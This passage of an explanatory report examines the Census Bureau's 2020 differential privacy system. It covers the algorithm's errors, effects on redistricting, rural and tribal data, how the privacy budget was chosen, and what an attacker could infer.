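Noisy counts that may be negative avoid the problem, because a spurious 4 on one block can offset a spurious −4 on another. Every count and the total can then have an expected squared error of 8/ε², however many blocks there are. If the figures must come from records, the total and the individual counts cannot always both be accurate. If the total is accurate, the squared error of some individual count must grow with the square of the logarithm of d. If every individual count is accurate, the squared error of the total can grow with d². These extra errors are slightly smaller under the Bureau's variant,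 and they arise only for some populations. They are largest when one block holds everyone and the rest are empty, as in the example of the 20 group members, and they vanish when all the counts are large.

The bias thus results from combining differential privacy with a particular file format. The Bureau could have avoided it by publishing the noisy counts as its official tables, but it would have needed new software and had to explain why a block was listed with −1.3 residents. It could also have made the tables agree with one another without creating records, since consistency does not require them. Whether the bias counts as avoidable depends on how much one values tables that look like an ordinary census.

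### BlueDown

Another part of the error came from how TopDown used its noisy counts, and a better calculation can remove it. Ghazi and four colleagues at Google published one, an algorithm called BlueDown, in *Science* on 5 November 2026, five months after the Commerce Department banned noise. BlueDown takes the same noisy counts and produces the same kind of file.

TopDown passes information only downwards. A county's figures depend on its own noisy counts and on the results for the state above it, but not on the noisy counts for its tracts. The tracts add up to the county, so the sum of their noisy counts is a second estimate of the county's count. Suppose the county's own noisy count has a variance of 4 and the tract sum has a variance of 12. An average that weights the county's count three times as heavily as the tract sum has a variance of 3, lower than that of either estimate alone.

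BlueDown uses this information by going through the hierarchy twice. The first pass starts at the blocks and moves up, combining each area's own counts with the sum of the estimates below it. The second starts at the nation and moves down, applying the rules and rounding at each level much as TopDown does, but using the improved estimates. Without the rules on negative and whole numbers, two such passes would give the most precise unbiased estimates possible from weighted sums of the noisy counts. The rules introduce some bias, though less than under TopDown for the smallest and largest counties and tracts.

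The obstacle was the amount of computation. To combine estimates properly, the program must track how the errors in 2,016 counts are related, which takes a 2,016 by 2,016 table for each area. The researchers noticed that TopDown treats all 63 race combinations alike when it adds noise, so two 32 by 32 tables hold the same information. This cut the time for each step of combining estimates from 10.8 seconds to a thousandth of a second and brought the total running time close to TopDown's. Two Bureau statisticians, Ryan Cumings-Menon and Pavel Zhuravlev, had already developed a similar regression, but without this shortcut or the full set of rules. The Bureau does not appear to have had a ready alternative in 2021.

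Since the true counts are confidential, the researchers treated the published 2020 file of person records as the truth. They added fresh noise to it ten times, with the same distribution and privacy budget as in the real census. They then ran both algorithms on each noisy version and compared the results with the original file. For individual race groups, BlueDown reduced the error by 21 to 36 percent at county level and by 12 to 16 percent at tract level. The next table gives the average error per area, summed over all 63 race combinations.

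| Level | TopDown | BlueDown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 420.3 | 397.7 | 5% |
| County | 152.8 | 123.2 | 19% |
| Tract | 40.9 | 35.7 | 13% |
| Block group | 48.4 | 47.2 | 2% |
| Block | 7.86 | 7.83 | 0.4% |

Blocks gain almost nothing because there is no lower level to draw on. The stand-in population came from TopDown, so its pattern of empty and occupied cells may differ from the one in the confidential file, where the exact percentages could also be different. However, the Bureau uses the same procedure to calculate margins of error for the 2020 data, and the differences between the algorithms barely varied across the ten runs at county level and below.

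The privacy guarantee is the same for both algorithms, because BlueDown uses only the noisy counts and the invariants that TopDown already had. About a fifth of the error in the county-level race figures was therefore not needed for the privacy guarantee. Achieving the same reduction with a larger budget would have weakened the guarantee considerably. In the Bureau's own experiment, raising ρ by 10 percent lowered the average error by only about 3 percent. The standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of ρ, so even if the error in the tables fell just as fast, reducing it by 19 percent would require ρ to be more than one and a half times as large.

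## Which places and groups lost accuracy

Noise that hardly matters in a count of 10,000 can make a count of 20 useless, and the error carries over into any rate calculated from it. If one person in a group of 20 dies during a year, the death rate is 5 percent. A published count of 10 would double that rate, and a count of 30 would cut it by a third.

Most studies of these losses used demonstration data, which the Bureau produced by running successive versions of its system on the 2010 census. The early versions added much more noise than the one used for the final redistricting file, which had an ε of 19.61. Many of the most alarming results therefore come from versions that the Bureau later changed.

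### Electoral districts

Noisy census counts could interfere with two legal requirements for drawing districts. Congressional districts within a state must have nearly equal populations, and more than half of the states keep them within one person of each other. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 can also require a district in which a racial or ethnic minority forms the majority.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, used demonstration data with ε at 4.5 and 12.2. With the less noisy set, they had a computer draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts, keeping every district's population within 0.1 percent of the average. 9,915 of those maps broke the limit when checked against the published 2010 populations, which swapping had left exact.

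The researchers also examined precincts, the small voting areas from which states often build districts. At ε = 12.2, a precinct's population was off by 18 people on average, or about 1 percent. The errors tended to lower the counts in racially mixed precincts and raise them in precincts where nearly everyone belonged to one group. The researchers suspected that one of the Bureau's accuracy targets was partly responsible. According to the National Academies, the Bureau had tuned the system so that, 95 percent of the time, the largest group's share of the population in any area of more than 500 people would stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the collected data. That target does less to keep counts accurate in areas with several groups of similar size. But racial makeup, party support and the other traits in the researchers' model explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation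 in precinct errors.

In August 2021 the Bureau released demonstration data with the final settings, and the team repeated its tests. The table shows the largest errors in the populations of 70 existing congressional districts in nine states.

| ε | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3,996 people | 3,805 people |
| 12.2 | 2,153 people | 2,164 people |
| 19.61 | 216 people | 319 people |

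An error of 319 people is less than 0.05% of a typical district's population. The larger ε probably explains only part of the last improvement, because the Bureau had also changed its post-processing and shifted accuracy towards larger areas. The bias against mixed precincts shrank by about half but did not disappear, because precincts are not part of TopDown's hierarchy.

Very small districts did not benefit in the same way. Kenny and colleagues re-examined a voting-rights case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York. They estimated each voter's race from the voter's name and the makeup of the block, then drew thousands of possible maps. Of the maps with two Black and Hispanic majority districts in the original 2010 data, 42 percent still appeared to have two at ε = 12.2, but only 20 percent at ε = 19.61. The Bureau reported that the final settings had increased the error in block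 counts, on which these estimates rely. The researchers warn against generalising from this one case.

In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) found much smaller effects despite using far more noise. They ran an early version of the program on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas, with a total ε of 0.25 to 2 for all levels below the nation. One test examined the regression that experts use in court to show that racial groups vote differently. This method fits a line relating each precinct's support for a candidate to its Hispanic share, then uses the line to estimate support in an all-Hispanic precinct.

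For a 2018 primary in Dallas County, estimated Hispanic support for Lupe Valdez was 87 percent in the original data. With ε at 1, the estimate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Most of this variation came from the 201 of the county's 827 precincts that had recorded fewer than ten votes. Without them, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and the average estimate matched the one from the original data.

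The studies reached different results partly because they tested different things. A regression over hundreds of precincts averages out many errors, whereas one bad district can put a whole map over a strict limit. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that the one-person limit makes sense, since the census was never that accurate. But Kenny and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has held that states must justify even population differences smaller than the census's expected error. With noisy data, a state can satisfy that rule using the published figures without knowing whether its districts had equal counts before the noise was added.

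The measured effect on some existing districts was tiny even before the final changes. According to the government's filing in Alabama's lawsuit, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021), the plaintiffs' expert reported that the April 2021 data lowered one legislative district's Black voting-age population by 0.14 percent.

### Rural counties and minority groups

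Early tests produced large errors for some small towns. Talking Points Memo's *The Census 'Time Bomb' Awaiting Joe Biden* reports that one run on 2010 data more than halved the populations of the Utah towns of Tabiona and Alton and raised Scofield's from 24 to 52. The Bureau's later changes reduced such errors.

Health researchers worried about death rates, which they calculate by dividing deaths by population. *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States* (Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery, 2020) found that an early version of the system changed these rates more for Black and Hispanic people than for White people. The changes were also larger in less populous and less urban areas.

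*Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision* gives two examples. In McCulloch County, Texas, the noisy data raised the calculated death rate for Black residents by about 32 percent. In Clarke County, Virginia, they lowered the rate for Hispanic residents by about 18 percent. The rates for White residents barely changed in either county.

The first demonstration file, from October 2019, had an ε of only 4 for its tables on people, so results from that period are a poor guide to the final release. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping to monitor health inequities* compared several versions of the demonstration data. Early versions overstated premature death rates among Black people and the gap in those rates between Black and White people. A newer version performed about as well as data without the new noise.

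Some problems for small groups remained at a larger ε. Mueller, in *County-level Discrepancies between SF-1 and DHC across the Rural-Urban Continuum*, examined the March 2022 demonstration data for the file on age, households and housing, which used an ε of 20.82. The noisy counts were close to the published ones on average, but he expected death rates and similar figures to become very inaccurate in many individual counties. Such errors matter to a state demographer who needs a figure for one county, even if they cancel out across many.

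Mueller concluded that "white and urban populations get to have accurate data" while others do not. Some of the most remote counties are 72 percent Black, 92 percent Hispanic or 94 percent American Indian, so inaccurate figures for these groups can affect most of the people who live there. The National Rural Health Association raised similar objections in *Rural Census Data and Privacy* (2022). The Bureau later raised the combined ε for people and housing from 40 in the March 2022 version to 53 in the final one, so the published file should be somewhat more accurate than the one Mueller tested.

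*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) compared two independent runs of the final system on the 2010 census. Between the runs, the errors in total population had a correlation of about 0.6 for precincts, block groups, and towns and cities, but about zero for tracts. Random noise alone would produce uncorrelated errors. The adjustments the Bureau makes after adding noise push many places' counts in the same direction each time, so many of the same places would gain or lose people in every run.

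### Tribal areas

Tribal governments had particular reason to be concerned. The National Academies count 337 reservations and trust lands in 40 states, some with fewer than 100 residents. Many are too small to get useful figures from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly sample, so they depend on the census. Almost 40 percent of reservations cross county lines, and a few cross state lines. TopDown's separate hierarchy improves accuracy for a state's Native areas taken together, but it does not include individual reservations as units.

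Tribes also lost detail because the Bureau published fewer tables. In 2010 it offered 61 tables for census tracts in its files on detailed racial, ethnic and tribal groups. For 2020 it planned only four, which covered total population, age and sex, household type, and whether people owned or rented their homes. It also lowered the minimum group size for the main file from 100 people to 22. A tribe with 50 members in an area could therefore get a published total that it would not have had in 2010, while a tribe with several hundred lost most of its tables. Studies that compare only the counts published in both years don't measure this loss of tables.

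### The errors that swapping had caused

Most of the comparisons above treat the published 2010 tables as the truth. That is sound for total population, which swapping left unchanged, but not for counts by race, which swapping had already altered. If the errors from swapping and differential privacy are independent, their variances add, so the gap between the old and new figures overstates the error of either method alone.

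The Bureau has never released its swapping program. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues wrote their own for *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025), basing it on Bureau publications, court documents and informal interviews with staff. They ran it on synthetic households that matched the 2010 tables in five states, with swap rates of 2 and 10 percent, which they considered the low and high ends of a realistic range. Dwork helped to invent differential privacy, so the team was not neutral, but it published its code.

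They then repeated an analysis of rural counties by Mueller and Santos-Lozada, with swapping in place of TopDown. Even at the 2 percent swap rate, relative errors for small racial groups were at least as large as TopDown's. This result depends on how far households moved. The simulation let a household swap with one in any other tract in the state, though it favoured nearby tracts. According to a Bureau report the researchers cite, swaps typically stayed within a larger area such as a county. A swap within a county cannot change that county's totals, so the simulation may overstate the county errors that actual swapping caused.

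At block level, their evidence points the other way. At realistic rates, swapping added less random variation to race counts than TopDown did.

Kenny and colleagues did not have to simulate swapping because they used the noisy measurement file from the 2010 demonstration data. Its errors average zero, so they could estimate the average bias without knowing the true counts, by subtracting the noisy counts from the published counts and averaging the differences over thousands of places. They could also estimate the typical size of the errors in the published counts, because the Bureau had published the variance of the noise.

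By this test, swapping and the final version of TopDown had similar errors in counts by race, from blocks up to tracts and towns. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount White people and undercount Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and TopDown had a smaller average bias. The estimates are imprecise, but they are stronger evidence than the simulation because they are based on the Bureau's real swapping and its final settings for TopDown.

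Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, reached a similar conclusion with synthetic data built from blocks in nine counties. They found that swapping and differential privacy gave comparable accuracy for minority groups, and that differential privacy gave stronger privacy. Ballesteros and colleagues note that this study swapped individual people, whereas the Bureau swapped whole households.

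Noise and swapping can distort results in opposite directions even when their errors are similar in size. In the voting regression, random errors in a precinct's racial makeup flatten the line, so racial groups appear to vote more alike than they do. Swapping makes areas look more racially mixed, so the same differences in voting appear over a narrower range of racial makeup, which makes the line steeper and exaggerates the divide. Giving larger precincts more weight nearly removes the effect of the noise, but Ballesteros and colleagues found that it did not do the same for swapping.

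### Undercounts and funding

The census also contains errors unrelated to privacy. Census workers miss some people, count others twice and put some homes in the wrong place. Kenny and colleagues compare the Bureau's estimates of these errors with the noise for a typical block, which had 23 residents in 2010.

| Source of error in a block's population | Average size |
|---|---|
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.5 people |
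| Other mistakes, such as wrong locations | 1.5 people |
| TopDown, final settings | 4.9 people |
| Swapping | 0 |

If we treat these averages as standard deviations, TopDown increased the total variance by about 75 percent. Errors from missed or wrongly included people average 0.4 in blocks with one to nine residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000, while TopDown's errors stay roughly constant. TopDown's noise is therefore probably the main source of error in the smallest blocks, but it matters much less than counting errors in the largest.

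Undercounts also fall unevenly across groups. The Bureau's Post-Enumeration Survey, which checks the census against an independent sample of households, estimated that the 2020 count missed a net 5.6 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations. The net undercount was 5.0 percent for Hispanic people and 3.3 percent for Black people, while the census overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.6 percent. On a reservation with 1,000 residents, a 5.6 percent undercount leaves out 56 people. The final system's average error was 16 people in either direction for official block groups, which typically have slightly more than 1,000 residents. But the noise does not correct the undercount, and it makes the count less accurate in undercounted places where it removes more people.

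Many federal programmes use census figures to distribute money. In a Penn State news article about his early results, Santos-Lozada warned that errors of more than 10 percent could change how much money programmes in an area receive. Kenny and colleagues put the federal funds that rely on census figures at more than $675 billion, or about $2,000 per resident. If all of that money followed headcounts, an error of 16 people would move about $33,000, and an undercount of 56 would cost a reservation about $114,000. These amounts are rough because real formulas also use other data, such as poverty rates. Because state totals are exact, noise in total population can only move money between places within a state.

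*Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (Steed et al., 2022) compares how errors already in the data and noise added for privacy affect federal school funding. The existing errors misdirected far more money than the added noise, and they particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. The study tested a hypothetical differentially private method, not TopDown, so it supports the general comparison but does not measure what any school district lost because of the 2020 system.

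### Why the new errors drew more protest

Before the Bureau adopted differential privacy, outsiders had not pressed it to change how it protected the data, according to the National Academies. By August 2022, prominent demographers were asking it to abandon the new method (Schneider 2022, *Researchers ask Census to stop controversial privacy method*, Associated Press).

This was partly because, as Desfontaines argued, the new errors were easier to see. Anyone could compare the demonstration data with the published 2010 tables and find a town whose population had halved, but outsiders could not check the errors from swapping because they had no unswapped data.

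The new tables also contained impossible figures. Some blocks had residents but only vacant homes, and others had occupied homes but no residents. Swapping moved whole households, so it did not break the link between people and homes. According to the National Academies, at least two private firms began selling versions of the redistricting file with such anomalies smoothed or otherwise altered.

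The protesters had a good case on total population. Swapping had preserved the headcount of every block, but the new system made nearly all headcounts below the state level inexact, and the error could be large for small towns and reservations. Local officials told the panel that inexact headcounts contradicted the idea of a census. Objections to the early demonstration data were also justified, since the errors were severe and the Bureau raised ε in response.

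The case was weaker for counts by race, because the best evidence suggests that swapping had caused errors of similar size. The critics had little way of knowing this. According to Kenny and colleagues' 2023 paper, the Bureau had not yet published a direct comparison of the two methods' errors. Publishing one would not have been simple, because the confidentiality of the 2010 answers still depended partly on keeping the details of swapping secret.

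## How the privacy parameter was chosen and what it means

The loss of accuracy in the 2020 tables depended on ε and on how the Bureau divided its privacy budget among the counts. For the redistricting data, the Bureau chose an ε of 19.61, more than three times the value in its first demonstration data. The real guarantee was stronger than this number suggests. Taken literally, 19.61 would provide almost no protection, but the Bureau measured privacy loss in a different unit and lost much of the information when it converted the result to ε.

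### From 6 to 19.61

According to *New DAS Phase*, a Census Bureau newsletter for data users, the choice of ε was made by the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which consisted entirely of senior career executives. In September 2019 the committee approved an ε of 6 for the first demonstration data. The Bureau's long-term goal was the lowest ε "that will support the legitimate needs of our users", according to its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019).

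| Release | People | Housing | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, first version | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, second version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's documents give different values for housing in the four releases before April 2021. *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (Census Bureau, 2021) gives 0.5 for all four. The 2019 memorandum gives 2 for the first, and Abowd and colleagues' paper on TopDown gives 2 for the first two.

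The Census Bureau kept ε for people at 4 until April 2021 so that any improvement between releases had to come from the algorithm. This made sense for engineers, but it left users judging data for a year and a half with far more noise than the Bureau intended to use. When users complained about errors in the November 2020 release, the Bureau replied that the errors came from the fixed ε and that future releases would not be held to it.

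### How an accuracy target set the budget

According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the Bureau tuned the April 2021 settings to meet its accuracy target for redistricting. The target required the largest racial or ethnic group's share of an area's population to be accurate to within 5 percentage points almost always.

Bureau staff looked for the smallest budget that would meet this target, using more than 600 runs on 2010 data. They could not use the 2020 responses, because settings chosen to suit confidential data reveal something about those data. Abowd and colleagues describe the search, which used ρ, the Bureau's own measure of the privacy budget. The staff first found roughly the smallest ρ that met the target at each geographic level while all the other levels had an unlimited budget. They then combined the levels from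 the top down. They started with the values they had found for the nation and the states, left the budget for all lower levels unlimited, and raised both values in proportion until the target was met again. Next they added the counties, and so on down to the blocks. The experiments took about five months and gave a total ρ of 1.095, which the Bureau reported as an ε of 12.2.

Designers of such systems usually fix the privacy loss and then maximize accuracy. The committee mostly did the reverse, asking for the smallest privacy loss that met a minimum accuracy standard. The strength of the privacy guarantee therefore depended on how much accuracy the committee required.

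The 12.2 version met the target, but the committee still raised ε to 19.61 on 8 June 2021. In its announcement the next day, the Census Bureau (2021) listed the comments that had influenced the decision:

- Figures for tribal areas, and for other places that fit badly into the geographic hierarchy, had become less accurate than in earlier versions.
- Errors differed systematically between small and large areas, and between racially mixed and uniform ones.
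- Users needed better counts by race and ethnicity at many levels.
- They also needed better figures for towns and tracts, and better occupancy rates for housing.

The Bureau dealt with some of these complaints by changing the hierarchy or the post-processing, which does not weaken the guarantee. It addressed others by using more of the privacy budget. It rejected a request for nearly perfect block data because no working privacy system could have provided it. All the comments on the list asked for more accuracy rather than more privacy.

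### Where the budget went

The committee also changed how the budget was divided. The table shows each level's share of ρ for the data on people, calculated from the fractions that Abowd and colleagues published.

| Level | April 2021 (ε = 12.2) | Final settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| States | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| Counties | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Tracts | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Custom block groups | 16.8% | 30.6% |
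| Blocks | 50.7% | 4.0% |

The total ρ for people rose from 1.05 to 2.56, but the part allocated to blocks fell from about 0.53 to 0.10. As a result, the average error in a block's population rose from about 3 people to almost 5, even though ε had increased. The average error for a county fell from about 5 people to less than 2.

Within each level, the Bureau divided the budget again among kinds of count. In April, only 0.1 percent of the tract budget went to total population, and nearly all the rest went to the 2,016 detailed counts. The final settings gave 38 percent to total population and 47 percent to counts by race and Hispanic origin. By the TopDown paper's formula, the new division and the larger budget together reduced the standard deviation of the noise added to a tract's total population from about 140 people to 2.5. The larger budget alone would have reduced it only to about 90.

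The largest share of the privacy budget for people, almost a third, went to the split of each state's population between its Native areas and the rest of the state. In April, that share was a tenth.

Different users wanted the privacy budget divided in different ways. Redistricting needs accurate counts by race for small areas that can be combined into districts nobody has drawn yet. The Bureau's yearly population estimates need accurate totals for existing places and detailed age data for counties.

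The division also affected which facts about a person the guarantee protected best. The Census Bureau's handbook gives separate values of ε for different facts. If Alice knows everything about Bob except which block he lives on within his block group, only the block counts can help her, and ε is 3.06. If she knows everything except his race, ε is 10.08. The new settings protected people's exact location better than the April version had, although the overall ε was higher.

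### Privacy and accuracy as a social choice

In 2019, Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte set out an economic theory of how to choose ε. Confidential data contain a limited amount of information, which an agency can use to publish accurate statistics or partly withhold to protect the people who supplied it. Everyone shares the same tables and the same ε, so the right choice depends on what accuracy and privacy are worth to the whole population. The agency should raise ε until the benefit of a little more accuracy no longer exceeds the harm from the privacy lost to get it.

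The Bureau could measure how much accuracy it would gain from a larger privacy budget. To decide whether that gain justified the added privacy risk, the committee would also have had to know how much the improvement mattered to users of the data and how much the extra exposure mattered to 331 million people.

Nobody had measured those preferences well enough to calculate the answer. Abowd and Schmutte wrote that progress would require a better understanding of what people would pay for privacy and for accurate statistics. The published account of the 2021 decision includes extensive accuracy tests and users' comments, but no estimate of how much respondents valued confidentiality. In practice, the 5-point target and the later complaints took the place of one.

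This probably favoured accuracy. States, researchers and tribal governments knew which figures they needed and could test each release, whereas most people who filled in the census form had no reason to follow a debate about ε. The Bureau could have surveyed people about concrete risks, such as a stranger learning their race from the tables. Asking about ε itself might not have helped, because few people could say what they would give up to lower it from 19.61 to 12.2. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and his colleague Michael Hawes accept that what counts as sufficient protection is a policy choice open to legitimate debate.

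### How the Bureau converted ρ to ε

The original definition of differential privacy puts a limit, set by ε, on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Noise drawn from a bell curve can't satisfy this definition at any finite ε. If the true count is eight instead of seven, the curve shifts by one, and far enough into the tail the ratio between the heights of the original and shifted curves exceeds any limit. Results that far out hardly ever occur, so zero-concentrated differential privacy allows large ratios as long as they are rare enough.

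To state this exactly, let P and Q be the probabilities of each possible output y for two neighbouring databases. The Bureau used the version in which neighbours differ by the replacement of one record. The distance between P and Q, called the Rényi divergence of order λ, must satisfy

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln Σ P(y)^λ · Q(y)^(1−λ) ≤ ρλ for every λ > 1.

The sum is the average, under P, of the ratio P(y)/Q(y) raised to the power λ − 1. A higher λ gives more weight to the largest ratios, so the condition limits both how large the ratios are and how often large ones occur. When an agency publishes several sets of noisy counts, the ρ for all of them together is the sum of their individual values.

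A given ρ does not correspond to a single ε. It corresponds to a whole curve of pairs of ε and δ, where δ is the small allowance in the looser definition of differential privacy. A smaller δ requires a larger ε. One simple conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The Bureau chose a δ of one in ten billion. With ρ at 2.63, this formula gives an ε of 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 23.03), or about 18.2. A tighter formula gives 17.44, which is the overall value in the Bureau's handbook.

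The published 19.61 was higher because the Bureau converted the budgets for people and housing separately, to 17.14 and 2.47, and then added the results. Adding the two values of ρ first and converting once gives 17.44. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) traced the Bureau's calculation through its documents and code. Abowd and colleagues explain that the Bureau added the separate values to make comparison with earlier releases easier.

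Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. An output with a one in 330 million chance if Bob gave one answer could be almost certain if he gave another. Even at an ε of 17.44, the factor would be more than 37 million.

But ratios like these would almost never occur. If the noise came from a continuous bell curve, the natural logarithm of the ratio would also follow a bell curve, with a mean of ρ and a standard deviation of √(2ρ). At the final settings these are 2.63 and 2.29, so a typical ratio is about e^2.63, or 14. A ratio of 330 million is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a ratio at least that large is less than one in a trillion.

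The Census Bureau made the misunderstanding more likely by calling an ε of 19.61 "exponentially higher" than one of 12.2. The factor e^ε grew about 1,650-fold between the two versions, but the total ρ grew only 2.4-fold. If the Bureau had kept the same division of ρ among the counts, this increase would have reduced the standard deviation of the noise by about 35 percent.

### What an attacker could achieve

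The guarantee is easier to understand in terms of how often an attacker could be right. Suppose Alice knows every record in the census except Bob's, which she has narrowed down to two possibilities, A and B. She chooses a rule for when to conclude from the published data that Bob's record is B. Her false positive rate is how often she concludes B when the record is A, and her success rate is how often she concludes B when the record is B.

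Under the original definition, a rule with a false positive rate of α has a success rate no higher than the smaller of e^ε · α and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α). At an ε of 19.61 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the second formula gives the limit, which is 99.9999997 percent. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached the same figure in a 2022 report for the Bureau, cited by Terada and colleagues. JASON also tried other pairs of ε and δ that follow from the same ρ, and the lowest limit any of them gave was 99.7 percent.

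Terada and colleagues avoided the conversion and worked directly from ρ. Alice's rule reduces the published data to a yes or a no, which can't increase the Rényi divergence. They therefore looked for the highest success rate at which her answers still satisfy the definition for every λ, in both directions. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the highest success rate is 69.84 percent, so if Bob's record is B, any rule with that false positive rate will miss it at least 30 percent of the time.

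To put this on the familiar scale, they calculated which ε under the original definition would give the same limit. Solving e^ε × 0.01 = 0.6984 gives ε = ln(69.84), or 4.25. The table shows results for three false positive rates, along with an estimate that treats the Bureau's noise as a continuous bell curve.

| False positive rate | Highest success rate, from ρ | Equivalent ε | Estimated highest success rate | Equivalent ε |
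|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

The equivalent ε rises again at 10 percent because the second formula becomes the stricter one there. The estimates in the right-hand columns are not proven limits, but Kifer and colleagues ran a simulation with a million samples for each of the two possible databases, and its results matched the estimated success rates to two decimal places.

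Each equivalent value of ε holds only at its own false positive rate, so the census does not satisfy the original definition with an ε of 4.25. These results also do not prove that the protection was strong, because at a false positive rate of 5 percent, the proven limit still allows Alice to succeed almost 95 percent of the time.

Her conclusions also depend on what she believed beforehand. If A and B seemed equally likely and her 1 percent rule picks B, she can be up to 98.6 percent sure of B. If she had thought there was only a 1 percent chance of B, the same result makes her at most 41 percent sure. Few real attackers would know every other record in the country, so most would do worse than this. But the limit applies only to databases with the same invariants and to the redistricting data. The committee later approved separate settings for the file on age, households and housing, which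 revealed more.

Abowd and Hawes report how the Bureau's reconstruction attack performed against the March 2022 demonstration data, which had an ε of 20.82 for people. With census-quality outside data, the attack correctly re-identified 27.4 percent of the population, down from 75.5 percent under the 2010 swapping. The added noise therefore prevented most of this attack's correct re-identifications even though ε was nominally very large, but another attack might do better.

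### Too weak and too costly

Critics questioned whether the chosen settings protected privacy enough and whether they harmed the data too much. Terada and colleagues cite two teams that doubted an ε of 19.61 gave adequate protection: Kenny and colleagues, and Mueller and Santos-Lozada. Both teams had also studied how much the new method reduced accuracy. The National Academies found that the system had delayed the data, greatly reduced how much was available and made some of it worse.

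Both complaints can be right because they concern different quantities. The total ε covers everything that Bob's record could affect, while the error in any one figure depends on the part of the budget assigned to it. The noisy total for Bob's block received about 0.005 percent of the budget for people. On its own, that count would have an ε of about 0.1, so its noise had a standard deviation of 89 people before post-processing. Alice can combine all 65 or so noisy counts that include Bob, but a town planner may need only one.

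Between April and June 2021, the Bureau shifted the overall balance towards accuracy, but it also changed how the privacy budget was divided. As a result, block counts became less accurate and people's exact locations became better protected. News coverage made the choice sound simpler. News Center Maine asked readers to picture a dial between privacy and accuracy, which the Bureau had turned towards accuracy.

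Some of the noise was also unnecessary for the guarantee. The value of ρ is only an upper limit on the privacy loss. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, calculated the exact loss for the later file on age, households and housing. An earlier method had needed about 1,000 hours of processor time for each of 946 budget allocations, and theirs needs half an hour. They found that the Bureau could have kept the same guarantee with 15 to 25 percent less variance in the noise, which would have lowered its standard deviation by 8 to 13 percent. They did not analyse the redistricting data, where the possible reduction may be different.

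## Whether affected people could check the costs

Unlike swapping, the 2020 system did not depend on secrecy, and the Bureau published its code, its privacy budget and the exact distribution of its noise. Yet for about three years after the redistricting data came out, a county planner could not find the margin of error for a published count.

### What users needed and what they got

| User | Needed to know | What the Bureau released |
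|---|---|---|
| County planner | The likely error in a particular 2020 count | 2010 test data from October 2019, later summaries of average errors, and files for calculating 2020 margins of error by October 2024 |
| Tribal government | The likely error for its own reservation, early enough to influence the settings | The same files at the same times |
| Redistricting expert | Whether the adjustments made after the noise skewed counts by race | The unadjusted 2020 counts in June 2023 |

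In July 2018 the Bureau asked users which census data they needed, and many replied that they needed all of it. Bouk and boyd point out in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the Bureau did not tell users it was planning a major change in how it produced the data. Its chief scientist announced the plan on a blog a month later.

*Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy 2026), an essay first published in 2022, is the fullest account of what followed. It draws on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews. The Bureau gave boyd inside access and partly funded Sarathy, so the essay explains the officials' reasoning well but may be too sympathetic to it.

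The Bureau first published computer code, which it thought would inform users. Most of them wanted to see how the system would change figures they already knew, so in October 2019 the Bureau released the first demonstration data. That December, users presented their tests at a National Academies workshop. The co-chairs, Joseph Hotz and Joseph Salvo, summarised the main complaints: unreliable figures for small areas and some groups, population counts that were inconsistent over time, and bias from post-processing.

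The Bureau used these results to find faults in the system, but many participants left angry. Officials saw the data as a draft that users were helping to improve, while users wanted to know how much to worry about their future work. The Bureau then added newsletters, webinars and advisory groups. It published its introductory handbook in November 2021, three months after the redistricting data.

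The National Congress of American Indians and the Alaska Federation of Natives asked the Bureau to discuss the new method in its formal consultations with tribes. The National Congress also wanted state-level figures for tribal areas to stay exact, but the Bureau refused, according to *Noise, Numbers, and the New Normal for U.S. Census Data*. The final settings made those figures more accurate but not exact.

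### Why the tests were hard to interpret

Only the Bureau knew the true counts. It made the demonstration data from the confidential 2010 file, but outsiders could compare them only with the published 2010 tables, which swapping had altered. Suppose a tract had 40 Black residents, the published table showed 36 and the demonstration data showed 41. An outsider would calculate an error of five, although the new system's error was only one.

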